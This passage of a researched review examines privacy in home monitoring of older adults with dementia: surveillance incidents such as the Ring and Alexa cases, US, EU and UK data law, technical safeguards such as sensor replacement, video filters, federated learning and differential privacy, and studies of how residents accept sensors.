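The best-documented misuse of home recordings involves Ring, a camera maker that Amazon bought in 2018. In a 2023 complaint, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, alleged that Ring had let any employee or contractor watch customers' private videos. One employee viewed thousands of recordings of women over several months, from cameras in places such as bathrooms and bedrooms, and stopped only when a colleague noticed. Ring could not determine how many others had done the same because it had not kept track of who opened which video.

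The complaint covered two other failures. Ring had used customers' videos to train algorithms without proper consent, relying on a line in its terms about "product improvement and development". It had also been slow to protect accounts against attackers who try passwords stolen from other websites, and intruders got into the accounts of about 55,000 American customers. Some intruders spoke through the cameras to threaten or insult people, including elderly people.

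Ring settled for $5.8 million and had to delete the older videos and anything it had built from them. In 2024 the FTC began sending more than $5.6 million in refunds to 117,044 customers, about $48 each. Ring told The Hill that it had fixed the problems on its own years before the inquiry began, which may well be true, but customers had no way to find out at the time.

In the Alexa case, also from 2023, the FTC said Amazon told users they could delete their voice recordings and location data, but kept some of the data for years after they asked for deletion and used it to improve Alexa. The Department of Justice announced the federal court order, and Amazon paid a $25 million penalty. The penalty depended mainly on a law protecting children under 13, and no equivalent federal law protects older adults' voice recordings. However, the order also bars Amazon from using recordings that adults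 have asked it to delete.

Families use devices such as Ring and Alexa for dementia care, although neither was designed for it. The Markup's *How Big Tech Is Pitching Digital Elder Care to Families* (2021) described tools that Google, Amazon and Apple offered for monitoring older adults during the pandemic.

In March 2025 Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined the software company Advanced £3.07 million over a 2022 ransomware attack. The attackers got in through an account without a second login check and took the personal information of 79,404 people. For 890 people who received care at home, the stolen data included instructions for getting into the house. Monitoring companies hold similar details, and Taking Care records information about its users' key safes.

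More recent camera incidents range from discovered weaknesses to actual spying:

- In November 2025 South Korean police announced the arrest of four people whom they accused of hacking about 120,000 cameras in homes and businesses. Some of the suspects had allegedly sold sexual footage from them.
- In July 2026 Dutch intelligence services reported that Russian hackers had taken over security and doorbell cameras to watch NATO bases and arms routes to Ukraine, according to PCWPlus' *Bejárati ajtók és kaputelefonok kameráit használták hírszerzésre orosz hekkerek*.
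- The same month, Pravda's *Hekeri si mohli pozerať videá zo spální aj detských izieb* (2026) described five registered flaws affecting about 1.1 million cheap cameras. Hackers could have watched bedrooms, which is different from evidence that they did.
- In November 2026 홍 (2026), in *가정용 홈캠, 사생활 유출 취약점 확인*, reported numerous security flaws across ten home cameras sold in South Korea. Some of the flaws would let an outsider see into the home.

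Strangers and company staff have watched people in their homes, a company has kept and reused recordings that it had told customers they could delete, and thieves have stolen home-care records. Other dangers are still fears, though the contracts could allow them. None of these cases involved an insurer cutting somebody's cover because of sensor data, or a bankrupt monitoring company selling records of its customers' daily routines. Most publicly known cases involve cameras, partly because a leaked bedroom video is easy to recognise as harm, while somebody whose bathroom visits were copied for a year might never find out.

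### United States: the supplier decides

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the US federal health-privacy law, covers only certain organisations, although many Americans assume it protects all health information. It applies to "covered entities", which are health insurers, clearinghouses that process medical claims, and care providers that bill electronically. It also applies to their "business associates", companies that handle patient information on their behalf. HIPAA can therefore protect a heart rate reading on a hospital's server but not the same reading in an app that the patient bought.

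A monitor usually falls under HIPAA when a hospital, doctor or Medicare-certified home health agency supplies it as part of care. BioIntelliSense, whose wearable reaches patients through health providers, treats its data as protected. Aline's *Mobile Care Privacy Notice*, for an app that care operators use, contains the same commitment for data the company receives while performing services under HIPAA. Sensi.AI's HIPAA addendum applies only if the care agency is a covered entity. An agency that bills Medicaid electronically generally is one, but an agency that invoices families monthly for bathing and companionship may not be.

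HIPAA does not apply when a daughter orders a wristband online. Intuition Robotics states that its services are not subject to the law because it provides them at the user's request, but it calls itself "HIPAA compliant" on the ElliQ question-and-answer page. These statements are compatible because the company promises in its policy to follow HIPAA's rules voluntarily as far as reasonably possible. However, that promise doesn't give the user HIPAA's legal protection. Sensi.AI claims HIPAA certification on its *Frequently Asked Questions* page, although the US government issues no such certificate.

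Even where HIPAA applies, a provider may use and share information for treatment, payment and its own operations without asking the patient, so an insurer can routinely receive monitoring data. The provider may also tell relatives what they need to know for their part in the care, unless the patient objects. HIPAA gives patients the right to see their records and to be told of breaches, and a regulator can fine providers that violate it, but patients cannot sue under HIPAA itself.

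For consumer devices, the main federal protection is the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Ring case rested on it. The Act works well against companies that break their promises, but poorly against those that disclose their practices in long policies few people read. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the Act, but it can fine one for breaking a specific rule, such as the Health Breach Notification Rule, which covers many health apps outside HIPAA. Companies covered by that rule must tell users and the FTC when someone obtains identifiable health data without authorisation, including through the company's own unauthorised sharing. In 2023 the FTC used the rule against GoodRx, a prescription-discount service that had passed health information to advertisers, and GoodRx paid $1.5 million.

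The rule applies to a "personal health record" that can draw data from several sources and exists mainly for the individual. A family app that combines data from a wristband and a smart scale probably qualifies, but an agency's dashboard probably does not, because it exists mainly for the agency.

Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act has applied to most companies since March 2024, and it protects health information that software infers from other data. A motion-sensor log may be covered once a company uses it to estimate someone's memory or sleep. The company needs consent from the person the data describes, unless it needs the data to provide a product that person requested. Agreeing to general terms of use doesn't count as consent, and people can sue over violations. The Act doesn't cover data that HIPAA already protects or people acting as employees, so it gives paid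 carers little protection. Connecticut and Nevada also have rules on consumer health data, but only the state can enforce them.

Using a microphone to record a conversation without permission can be a crime. Federal law allows recording if one participant agrees, but about a dozen states, including California, Florida and Washington, generally require everyone's agreement when the conversation is private. Sensi.AI's sample terms have the person who switches on the system consent on behalf of anyone who enters the home, but also forbid recording anybody without their permission. A client can't consent for her neighbour, so in states that require everyone's agreement, the agency needs to tell visitors about the recording, probably with at least a sticker on the door.

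### European Union: the data decides

In European law, protection depends on the type of information rather than the type of supplier. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers nearly all organisations that handle personal data, and gives extra protection to data concerning health. In 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this extra protection extends to data from which somebody can deduce a sensitive fact. A record of kettle use is not health data in itself, but a company that uses it to detect confusion would struggle to argue that the result is not health data.

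To process health data, an organisation needs both an ordinary legal basis and one of a few exceptions to a general ban. For home monitoring, the relevant exceptions are explicit consent, the provision of health or social care under a duty of confidentiality, and the protection of someone's life when they cannot consent. Determining how a company should obtain consent from a person with dementia, and who may decide for someone who cannot, is harder than the law's wording suggests.

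The GDPR distinguishes a "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, from a "processor", which acts on the controller's instructions. CarePredict describes itself as a processor for European users, with its customer as controller. It also claims a legitimate interest in using the data for its own research and machine learning. A processor that sets its own purposes for the data becomes a controller for those purposes, so CarePredict is probably responsible as a controller for its AI training.

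The controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting anything likely to put people at high risk. This is a written analysis of what it plans to do, whether that is necessary, what could go wrong and how it will reduce the risks. European regulators look for warning signs such as sensitive data, systematic monitoring, vulnerable people and new technology, and two are normally enough to require an assessment. Putting AI sensors in the homes of clients with dementia involves all four. A useful assessment would have to explain why a care agency needs nightly bathroom counts and whether an alert after three unusual nights would be enough. The controller must report a data breach within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put people at risk, and the largest fines reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

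The AI Act adds rules about the software itself, in stages:

| Date | What applies | Meaning for home monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain practices | No exploiting the vulnerabilities of age or disability to cause serious harm; no inferring workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons |
| August 2026 | Transparency duties | Users must know that they are talking to a machine; people must know when software reads their emotions |
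| December 2027 (first planned for August 2026) | Duties for listed "high-risk" uses | Emotion recognition; pricing of health and life insurance; decisions on public benefits |
| August 2028 (first planned for August 2027) | Duties for AI in regulated products | Includes many medical devices |

The last two dates come from amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Parliament and Council negotiators agreed on the dates in May 2026, but vendors should check the final text in the EU's Official Journal before relying on them. The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, human oversight and records of how the system behaves.

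Many home monitors may never come under those duties. A system that notices a late breakfast and texts a daughter is not on the high-risk list, and it is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as detecting disease. Vendors therefore have a reason to describe their products as monitoring "wellbeing" rather than "dementia". The ban on reading workers' emotions might affect products like Sensi.AI's more. Sensi.AI advertises software that identifies sentiment from the sound of a voice. An agency in the EU that used such software to rate a carer's mood on shift would need to show a medical or safety reason.

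### United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, alongside the Data Protection Act 2018. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since loosened some rules. Since early 2026, organisations have been able to use personal data to safeguard a vulnerable person, as a "recognised legitimate interest", without weighing this against the person's interests. They still need a separate condition to use health data. Since June 2026 they have also had to run a complaints procedure and acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. The country has no general AI statute, but since April 2024 makers of connected consumer devices have had to avoid universal default passwords and state how long they will provide security updates.

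Taking Care's policy shows how a company applies these rules to a home sensor. Its main legal basis is that it needs the data to fulfil a contract, and for health information it relies on the condition for health or social care, so it doesn't ask for consent to the monitoring itself. That is lawful in principle, but the contract basis applies only if the person the data describes is a party to the contract, and the company says its customer is typically a nominated contact. If a daughter signed the contract for her father, the company would need another basis for using his data. It names others, such as protecting a user's life or wellbeing, but these fit an emergency better than a daily record of when he leaves the house.

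Anyone unhappy with the answer can complain to the ICO for free. The UK rules also give the user a right to a copy of the data, which could be the simplest way for him to see what his daughter sees.

### One wristband, two suppliers

In a hypothetical case, Frank is 79, has mild cognitive impairment and can still decide for himself whether to wear a monitor. His daughter Anna buys him a wristband online, under terms like CarePredict's, and he agrees to try it. A year later he needs help with washing, and Anna hires a care agency that supplies all its clients with the same model, which measures the same things as before.

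| Where Frank lives | Anna buys the wristband | The agency supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle: HIPAA | Does not apply | Applies if the agency is a covered entity, for example because it bills Medicaid electronically |
| Seattle: Washington's health-data law | Applies to the vendor | Applies to vendor and agency, except for data that HIPAA protects |
| Seattle: FTC Act | Applies to the vendor | Applies to the vendor, and to a commercial agency |
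| Munich: GDPR | Anna's private use is exempt; the vendor's is not | The agency is controller; the vendor is controller for its own purposes |
| Munich: impact assessment | The vendor's job, if the risk is high | The agency's job, with the vendor's help |
| Leeds: UK data protection | As in Munich | As in Munich, with complaints to the ICO |

Anna ordered the product in Seattle, but the data describes Frank. Washington's law partly addresses this by requiring the vendor to have either Frank's own request or his consent, so Anna's order is not enough. In a state without such a law, her click on "I agree" might have been the only agreement recorded.

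In Munich and Leeds, the same purchase falls under an exemption for purely personal or household activity, so Anna needs no impact assessment to look at her father's sleep data on her phone. The exemption doesn't cover the vendor that stores the data, which makes the vendor's claim to be only a processor hard to defend. If Anna is exempt and the vendor only follows her instructions, nobody is responsible for Frank's data. A regulator would probably treat the vendor as a controller, at least for its analytics and AI training.

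Frank's legal position improves when the agency arrives. In Europe, the agency is an accountable data controller and must assess the risks before it installs anything. In Seattle, he may gain the right to see his records under HIPAA. But more people now receive the data, including the agency's managers and perhaps a public payer, and refusing the wristband becomes more awkward if the agency treats it as part of its service. The wristband also starts to record how long each carer spends with him, so the agency needs a lawful reason to monitor its staff.

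The new rules don't automatically cover the first year of data. It remains under the consumer terms in the account Anna opened, and the vendor may keep it for a "commercially reasonable time" after she closes the account. If the agency imports that year into its own records, HIPAA can protect the agency's copy while the vendor's original remains outside HIPAA. Frank would have to ask for deletion twice, and he may not know that there are two copies. In Europe, CarePredict would also direct him to the customer to withdraw consent, and in the first year the customer is Anna, who wanted him to wear the device.

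Under contextual integrity, the norms of Frank's relationship with his daughter or his nurse would determine who should see the data about his nights. American legal protections depend mainly on who supplied the wristband and how they bill. European law is closer to contextual integrity because it requires a purpose and limits the data to what that purpose needs, but a regulator usually learns of a badly run home monitor only after somebody complains. To complain, Frank would have to notice the problem, remember it and write to the right office.

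## Do technical safeguards protect privacy, and what do they cost?

Technical safeguards can limit what a device records, shows or transmits before anyone complains. Engineers can apply them to the sensor, the picture a caregiver sees, the computer that analyses the data, the stored data, or the training of the software. A safeguard at one of these points usually does not change the others, so families learn little from a label such as "privacy-preserving" unless they know where the protection applies.

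### Replacing the camera

Replacing a camera with a sensor that cannot take an ordinary picture mainly protects physical privacy. A depth map still shows the outline of a body, dressed or not. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues note that installers often restrict depth sensing to areas such as beds or doorways because continuous three-dimensional monitoring raises privacy concerns.

Huang, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from High-Resolution Depth and Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB*, measured how much accuracy software loses without a normal colour image. Their system, designed for indoor robots, labelled objects such as sofas using a detailed depth map and a colour image of only 16 by 12 pixels. The scores below give the average overlap between the labelled and true areas, where 100 is perfect. The software differs between rows, so small gaps mean little.

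| Input | Rooms from the training collection's own test set | Rooms from a different collection |
|---|---|---|
| Full colour and depth | 71.2 | 50.6 |
| 16 × 12 colour and depth | 72.2 | 41.2 |
| Depth only | 68.4 | 37.7 |
| 16 × 12 colour only | 40.6 | 17.7 |

The safeguard did not lower performance in the first column but lowered it by about nine points in the second. The second column is closer to care at home, because a manufacturer cannot train its software in each customer's flat. *HOMER* (2026) makes the same point about radar, which has to work in homes where it was not trained.

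How well thermal sensors protect privacy depends on their resolution. Lahr, Schulze and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice*, warn that thermal images can still show who somebody is and what they are doing. The sensor in *Sensor-Stack Limits on Contactless In-Bed Body Position* (2026) is too coarse to distinguish a face from the back of a head, which protects the sleeper's privacy but makes it hard to tell whether they are lying face up or face down. A hardware limit like this is more dependable than a setting. For example, Patidar, Arakawa and colleagues (2026), in *OrganicHAR*, reduced their thermal image to 10 by 10 pixels for privacy, but their sensor can deliver more detail.

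Lahr and colleagues prefer radar and lidar to thermal cameras because a viewer could not readily identify anyone from their output. But *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) points to research in which software identified people by their walk from radar data, as the student experiment described earlier did with Wi-Fi. Breathing signals can also reveal who someone is, according to *Adaptive Attribute-Decoupled Encryption for Trusted Respiratory Monitoring in Resource-Limited Consumer Healthcare* (2026), and attempts to mask identity often make the monitoring less accurate. A radar panel in the bathroom therefore protects people from being seen much better than it protects them from having their data analysed.

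Radar also makes mistakes that someone could correct by looking at a camera image. It detected falls reliably in laboratories, but Lahr and colleagues cite a false-alarm rate above 50% in nursing homes. Training data may be part of the reason. *Radar-Based Fall Detection for Assisted Living* (2026) explains that many developers rely on scripted falls by young volunteers or mannequins, which under-represent slow collapses and faints. A pressure sensor under the mattress, tested on a geriatric ward, also had 32% false alarms for people leaving bed.

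Combining sensors helps somewhat. *Edge-Efficient Two-Stream Multimodal Architecture for Non-Intrusive Bathroom Fall Detection* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) paired a wall radar, which detects the body going down, with a floor vibration sensor, which detects the impact. The system was tested in a mock bathroom with the shower running, using staged falls. It classified 96.1% of its 2.56-second segments correctly and caught 88% of those containing a fall. In the trials where somebody dropped a heavy object (a mop), it caught only 64.4%.

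For everyday activities, privacy safeguards mostly reduce the detail a system can detect. Patidar and colleagues recorded 12 people making breakfast. With radar, lidar and a coarse thermal sensor, their software sorted the activity into four or five broad categories with 79% accuracy. Distinguishing eight or nine categories also required a smartwatch, a depth sensor and body-pose tracking, and accuracy was 73%. In five homes, over a week each, the system reached 74.2% accuracy. It also needed a video camera at the start so that an AI model could work out what the sensor patterns meant. The method cut the video sent to that model by about 90%, but families offered a "camera-free" product may want to ask whether it uses a camera during the first week.

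### Filtering the video

Another approach is to keep the camera but alter the image people see. For *I Don't Want to Become a Number*, Mujirishvili, Fedosov and colleagues (2024) built a video monitor with four switchable filters and a fall detector that removes the filter when it detects an apparent fall. They tried it at an assistive-technology centre in Bologna and in two sheltered-housing sites. Of the 32 participants, the team analysed data from 29: 13 older adults aged 65 to 87 and 16 staff, including occupational therapists, psychologists and technicians. Twelve of the older adults lived alone, and seven scored as dependent on care. The team did not report anyone's cognitive status.

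Participants watched themselves live on a large screen as they moved around, sat down, used a phone and then leaned over as if falling. They described their reactions aloud, gave an interview, ranked the filters and marked the rooms where they would accept each one. The older adults also chose who should see the filtered video.

| Setting | What the viewer sees | How the older adults responded |
|---|---|---|
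| Blurring or pixelating | The person, indistinctly | Least popular; unwelcome in bedrooms and bathrooms, and for relatives' eyes only |
| Avatar | A drawn figure in the person's pose | Most often ranked first; acceptable in most rooms |
| Elimination | The room without the person | About as many ranked it last as ranked it first or second; popular for bedrooms and bathrooms |
| Fall override | The real image, after a detected fall | Wanted in every room; the most widely shareable |

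Staff preferences were similar. One woman, aged 73, said of the pixelated picture that "you can still see that it is me". Elimination hides the most, but it divided people because the screen can show an empty room whether the system is working or broken. A participant aged 86 asked, "How do I know that it is really working?" All but one of the older adults would accept the system, most of them on conditions such as keeping control of it. The other, aged 87, wanted more doctors instead of cameras. Nobody lived with the monitor, so these are first impressions of a demonstration.

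Filters protect physical privacy, but they do less for anonymity than participants may have assumed. Several liked the avatar because it made everybody look alike, but a daughter who opens the video from her father's flat knows who the red figure is. Two staff members raised this objection. The avatar also copies the person's movements, which is what software needs to recognise someone by their walk. *Privacy-Preserving Action Recognition* (Ul Amin, Ayaz and colleagues, 2026), a review of 32 studies, includes research on removing signs of gender and identity from stick-figure skeletons, which implies that skeletons alone are not anonymous.

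The camera also still takes the full picture. Huang and colleagues point out that when software applies a filter after capture, the original can remain briefly in the system's memory. The fall override depends on this, because the monitor cannot show an image it has already deleted. The override also makes false alarms a more serious problem. If a camera's fall detector were as unreliable as the nursing-home radars, many of the unfiltered images would show someone who had not fallen and who, in a bathroom, might be naked.

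Some engineers train the software to discard private detail. In adversarial learning, one network learns to recognise actions while another learns to predict attributes such as gender from the same data, and the first is also trained to make those predictions fail. In one case that Ul Amin and colleagues describe, this lowered the second network's score from about 0.9 to 0.3, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while action recognition fell from 98% to 84%. But fewer than one in ten studies in the review tested an attacker who knew about the defence and adapted to it, so the studies probably overstate the protection.

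### Keeping the data at home

Edge processing analyses sensor data on a device in the home instead of sending the raw data to a company's servers. This protects informational privacy, mainly against the vendor and anyone who breaks into its systems. The loss of accuracy can be small. Wang and colleagues ran their bathroom detector on a Raspberry Pi, which took about 16 milliseconds to classify each segment. *Real-Time Fall Detection in Indoor Environments Using FMCW Radar* describes a detector on an even simpler chip that caught 13 of 14 falls without a false alarm. With so few falls, the true detection rate could be from about 69% to 99%, and the system still needs testing with older adults in real homes.

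However, the results of local processing still leave the house. If a device counts bathroom visits locally and sends the total to an insurer, the insurer learns as much as before. A neighbour can also infer some activity from wireless traffic, however the device handles its data.

A system that processes data "on the device" can still store raw recordings. In *Home Health System Deployment Experience for Geriatric Care Remote Monitoring*, Lee, Weakley and colleagues (2026) put vibration sensors in the homes of two women with dementia, aged 84 and 88, who lived alone. The team designed a model small enough to run in the home, but for research purposes they also saved the raw signals to a drive there and collected them by hand every week. Each sensor produced about 16 gigabytes a day and covered frequencies from 10 to 1,000 hertz. That range overlaps with the lower frequencies of human speech,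 so a family could reasonably ask whether anyone could recover words from the drive.

A system can store a daily total or an alert and delete the readings behind it, which limits what a thief, a court or a curious relative can find later. Lahr and colleagues recommend storing only what the patient's care requires and setting systems to delete the rest after a fixed period. But deleting the readings makes it harder to check what happened. The record of Ruth's night would be just "three bathroom visits, one outing", so her son could no longer see the 26 minutes that worried him, and her doctor could not see that the first two visits came little more than an hour apart. Nobody could run better software over the old data or work out why an alarm had failed.

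Summaries can also be more sensitive than the readings. If a company keeps a "cognitive health" score but deletes the readings behind it, the person loses the evidence needed to dispute it.

### Training without pooling the data

Companies improve their software by learning from many homes. Federated learning is a way to do this in which each home's device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changed model, which a server combines with the others. In the basic method, the server takes a weighted average,

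w = Σ (nₖ / n) wₖ,

where wₖ is the model from home k, nₖ the number of examples it learned from and n the total across all homes. The recordings stay put.

Under favourable conditions, federated learning is about as accurate as training on pooled data. In *Multi-Frequency Federated Learning for Human Activity Recognition Using Head-Worn Sensors* (2025), a federated model recognised activities with 69.4% accuracy on one dataset and 85.2% on another, against 70.0% and 84.9% for a model trained on pooled data. Performance worsens when homes differ. In *Toward Dignity-Aware AI*, Shao, Otani and colleagues (2025) divided a set of simulated falls and ordinary movements among five imaginary sites. With a random division, accuracy was 95.2% and the false-positive rate was 3.1%. When each site had a different mix of movements, accuracy fell to 88.7% and the false-positive rate rose to 7.5%. Real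 households differ in more ways than their mix of movements.

A company could avoid sharing altogether by training a separate model in each home. *FedAvg for HAR* (2026) tested this for activity recognition. Each local model beat the pooled model on its own user's data, but scored only 0.3 to 0.6 on all users' data, compared with 0.89 for the pooled model. A local model may therefore be both better and more private for learning one person's breakfast routine. But it can't learn to detect falls in most homes, because they have no recorded falls to train on.

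Federated learning leaks as well. Shao and colleagues warn that an attacker can sometimes infer facts about the training data from the updates that devices send. Differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise so that one record barely changes the result, is the main defence with a mathematical guarantee. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of outcomes S,

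Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

In differential privacy, a smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 1, including a record can make any outcome at most 2.7 times more likely, which is a reassuring limit. With ε = 5, the limit is about 148 times, which is a weak guarantee, although it describes the worst case and actual leaks may be much smaller. Ul Amin and colleagues report that the accuracy of one video system dropped from 98% without protection to 76% at ε = 5 and about 45% at ε = 1.

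The guarantee also covers the people whose data trained the model, but it does not protect the person the finished product monitors, since the product will infer as much about her as about anyone else.

### Being seen and being recorded

Much of this engineering addresses who could extract or identify the data, but residents often worry first about being seen undressed. In *Eyes on privacy*, a 2023 online survey, 146 people rated how much privacy 25 activities need, from 1 to 4. Gardening scored 1.43 and washing dishes 1.82, while showering scored 3.55, using the toilet 3.70 and sex 3.90. Brushing teeth needed far less privacy than other bathroom activities, so the room alone is a poor guide to how much privacy an activity needs. The respondents' average age was 37, and few needed care, so the survey shows what younger people expect to feel.

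An earlier study described in the survey asked about eating, undressing and falling. Most participants rejected video of somebody undressing, and most accepted unfiltered video of a fall. These preferences conflict when somebody falls in the shower, and a filter alone cannot satisfy both. The older adults in Bologna chose the same combination for their bathrooms, pairing elimination with the fall override.

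The mismatch is not complete, because the Bologna participants also worried about information reaching the wrong people and were more willing to share it with those they knew personally. But they had little chance to judge that risk, because the demonstration showed them the filters and not the network. Encryption or federated learning may protect a resident well without giving her any reason to feel safer. A plain white radar box may reassure her because it has no lens, even though it records her breathing all night.

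Making devices discreet adds to the problem. Lee and colleagues replaced bare circuit boards with white units that plug into the wall, partly because older people didn't want visitors to notice them and partly to stop people with dementia from tampering with them. In the first home, the woman had unplugged sensors despite sticky notes asking her not to, and could not remember doing so. Unplugging them may have been her only way to refuse. A discreet sensor spares her embarrassment in front of guests, but Lahr and colleagues warn that people are more likely to forget such sensors are there. The redesigned device therefore leaves her with less decisional privacy.

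Some safeguards are easy to check without technical knowledge. A technician in Bologna suggested a sliding cover for the camera, and older participants asked for a display of what other people could see of them. With such a display, a resident could confirm that her daughter sees an avatar, but not whether the company had kept the original video. For that she would have to rely on an inspector or the company's word.

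## Do older adults accept being monitored?

In several small studies, one of which included people with dementia, older adults who let researchers put sensors in their homes for months were mostly content with them at the end. These studies do not show that most older adults would accept monitoring, because people who dislike the idea rarely volunteer for a year of it, and researchers have counted very different things as acceptance. Strictly, acceptance means being willing to have a system and keep living with it, and a person who never complains may still be far from willing.

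### A year with a depth sensor

*I had eyes on me to help me* (Oh, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account from people with MCI. It analyses interviews with people in Philadelphia who had lived with a depth sensor in their living room for 12 months. The sensor measured how they walked so that software could pick up early signs of a fall risk. It sent raw depth data to cloud storage, and an algorithm turned the data into silhouettes and daily gait summaries. Team members visited every 12 weeks and phoned in between.

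Of the 78 people who enrolled, 67 finished. Two died, and nine withdrew because of installation or internet trouble, physical inactivity, or personal matters unrelated to the study. The team picked 30 of the 67 at random and analysed their exit interviews. All 30 lived alone. Twenty-six were women, about three-quarters were Black, and the average age was 73.

A large majority of participants were positive about the sensor. One woman of 70 felt as if there was "somebody watching over me". Five people liked the thought that someone would know if they fell and could not get up, and help had come too late for neighbours of two of them. But a woman of 78 doubted that anybody was watching round the clock, and did not think the sensor mattered much to her safety unless she could talk to the person watching. Most participants hardly noticed the sensor and said it had not affected their routine or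 independence.

The unease is easier to see in what people did. Many had worried at first about being seen undressed. Learning that the sensor produced only silhouettes reassured some, but others stopped walking around without clothes or wore thick coats indoors. Only two of the 30 used the word "privacy" when they talked about the effect of being monitored. One said the sensor did not intrude on it and the other complained mildly, so a search of the transcripts for that word would have missed the people who changed how they dressed at home.

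A 73-year-old man complained mildly that the sensor "steps on your privacy a little" but had no concerns about how the team collected his data. Oh and colleagues suggest that participants saw being watched and having data collected as separate matters, which fits the distinction between physical and informational privacy. The silhouette addressed the concern about being watched. However, the raw depth data, which is more detailed than a silhouette, still left the flat every day, and participants relied on the team's assurance that no third party would see it.

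Friends and relatives were sometimes more suspicious than the participants. When visitors asked one woman whether the sensor was recording them, she told them it was not monitoring them. She was probably wrong, since another participant's grandson set off fall notifications by jumping in front of his grandmother's sensor, apparently to see whether somebody would ring her again. Two participants let their neighbours believe that the device was a security camera, which gave them a sensible reason to welcome it that was unrelated to falls.

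### Willing and worried

Oh and colleagues interviewed people once, at the end, so they relied on people's memories of how they had felt at the beginning. Boise, Wild and colleagues (2013), in *Willingness of older adults to share data and privacy concerns after exposure*, surveyed 119 people at the start and again after a year. The participants were in a long-running Oregon study that used home sensors and computer use to look for cognitive change. More than 72% accepted the monitoring and were willing to let their doctor or family see the data, and that willingness stayed stable. But 60% had concerns about privacy or security, and these concerns increased over the year.

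Many people must therefore have been both willing and worried. If the two percentages describe the same people at the same time, the overlap is at least

72 + 60 − 100 = 32%,

or nearly a third of the participants. Someone in that third would count as a success in a study that asked only about willingness and as a problem in one that asked only about concern.

Boise and colleagues think that taking part may have made people more aware of the risks. If so, some participants first agreed because they had not thought about those risks. News about data leaks during the same year could have had a similar effect. The figures also predate the Ring and Alexa cases by ten years, so a group starting today might be more worried from the outset.

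The sensor platform developed in Oregon was later installed in five homes in San Antonio, Texas. In *Feasibility and acceptability of an in-home digital device health and activity assessment*, Mathews, Mulavelil and colleagues (2025) followed the seven residents for a year. Five were Hispanic and one was Black, two groups that most research of this kind has recruited in small numbers. All had motion sensors in each room, switches on the outside doors and an activity watch, and could add a bed mat, a pill box and a set of scales. At the end, six of the seven were satisfied with having the technology at home, and all seven were satisfied with the privacy.

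Seven people are too few to support a strong conclusion. Even if a third of all older adults were dissatisfied, a random group of seven would include no dissatisfied people about 6% of the time, since (2/3)⁷ ≈ 0.06. These seven were also not a random group. They had nearly 17 years of education on average, and five showed no impairment on a standard dementia rating.

Mathews and colleagues conclude that participants did not express privacy concerns, but the privacy figure comes from a question about how satisfied they were. A woman who had worried about the motion sensor in her bathroom could truthfully tick "very satisfactory" if she had asked about it and received a good answer.

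The residents' use of the devices was more mixed than their ratings. Three of the seven turned down the pill box and one turned down the bed mat. They wore the watch on 49% to 98% of days, and about half did not consistently wear it in bed. The bed mats produced data on 44% to 93% of days, partly because somebody had unplugged one. Mathews and colleagues class that as user error, but it may have been a deliberate break from monitoring.

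### Residents with dementia

Most acceptance studies exclude people with dementia, who are often the intended users of the technology. Johnson, Chen and colleagues (2026) included them in *The Lived Experience of Older Adults with Monitoring Technologies*. They interviewed eight residents, four of them with dementia, at two American long-term care facilities after the residents had lived with a ceiling radar sensor and a motion-sensing pendant for nine to twelve months. The interviewers chose times when residents were alert, asked simple questions, and paused if anyone showed distress.

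The residents, identified by pseudonyms, mostly spoke well of the system. Eliza, who had dementia, was sorry to lose it when the study ended because she had been glad it was watching her. Stacy, whom the researchers discuss alongside the residents with dementia, disliked it because "it has no heart. It's always looking at you". After some prompting, she added that it was there for a good reason and meant people could live at home without the danger of falling.

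Johnson and colleagues interpret this as a move from discomfort to pragmatism, and Stacy did say that her view had changed over time. But she may also have offered a more agreeable opinion because the interviewer kept asking. Both women also seem to have credited the system with preventing falls, when its job was to detect them. Another resident said bluntly that such devices are no help before you hit the floor. People who approve of a device because they misunderstand what it does might change their minds after a clearer explanation.

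Carol was the hardest to interview. She often answered "I don't know", and then told a long story about catching her foot in her walker one Christmas while looking for cotton to make a snowman. The researchers interpreted the story as a wish for the kind of help that monitoring could provide. Their method treats a researcher's interpretation of how participants understand their lives as a finding. Carol consistently denied any discomfort with the system, but her story expresses no opinion about sensors, and a researcher who expected her to dislike being watched could have interpreted it that way.

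The method is valuable because it lets people with dementia speak for themselves. Johnson and colleagues note that earlier research has focused on caregivers or on older adults whose cognition is intact. Relatives can report that a system helps them sleep, but they cannot report what it is like to undress beneath it. Relatives also influence who takes part, because in this study a family member or legal representative gave consent when the researchers judged that the resident could not. Johnson and colleagues also note that if a person with dementia refuses a device, others may treat the refusal as "resistance" to overcome rather than accept it as an answer.

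These eight had already moved into care, with staff in the building. Murray, who did not have dementia, thought a sensor was useful for calling somebody but said he would "have to have a human" as well. A person with dementia who lives alone might feel quite differently about a ceiling sensor that alerts a daughter two hours away, and neither the Philadelphia study nor this one can show how that person would feel.

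### The people who said no

Studies of what older adults think of sensors include only people who agree to take part. According to *A review of older adults’ acceptance of health monitoring tools*, older adults and their families often refuse devices that use images, sound or pressure, and manufacturers struggle to get such devices into homes or communities. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed people who distrusted the sensor. They recruited at information sessions in senior housing and community centres and followed up with those who showed interest, so their count leaves out people who were not interested.

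A little algebra shows how much this can matter. Let p be the share of people who join when researchers invite them, a the share of participants who end up accepting the system, and r the share who would have accepted it among those who stayed away. Acceptance among everybody invited is

A = p·a + (1 − p)·r.

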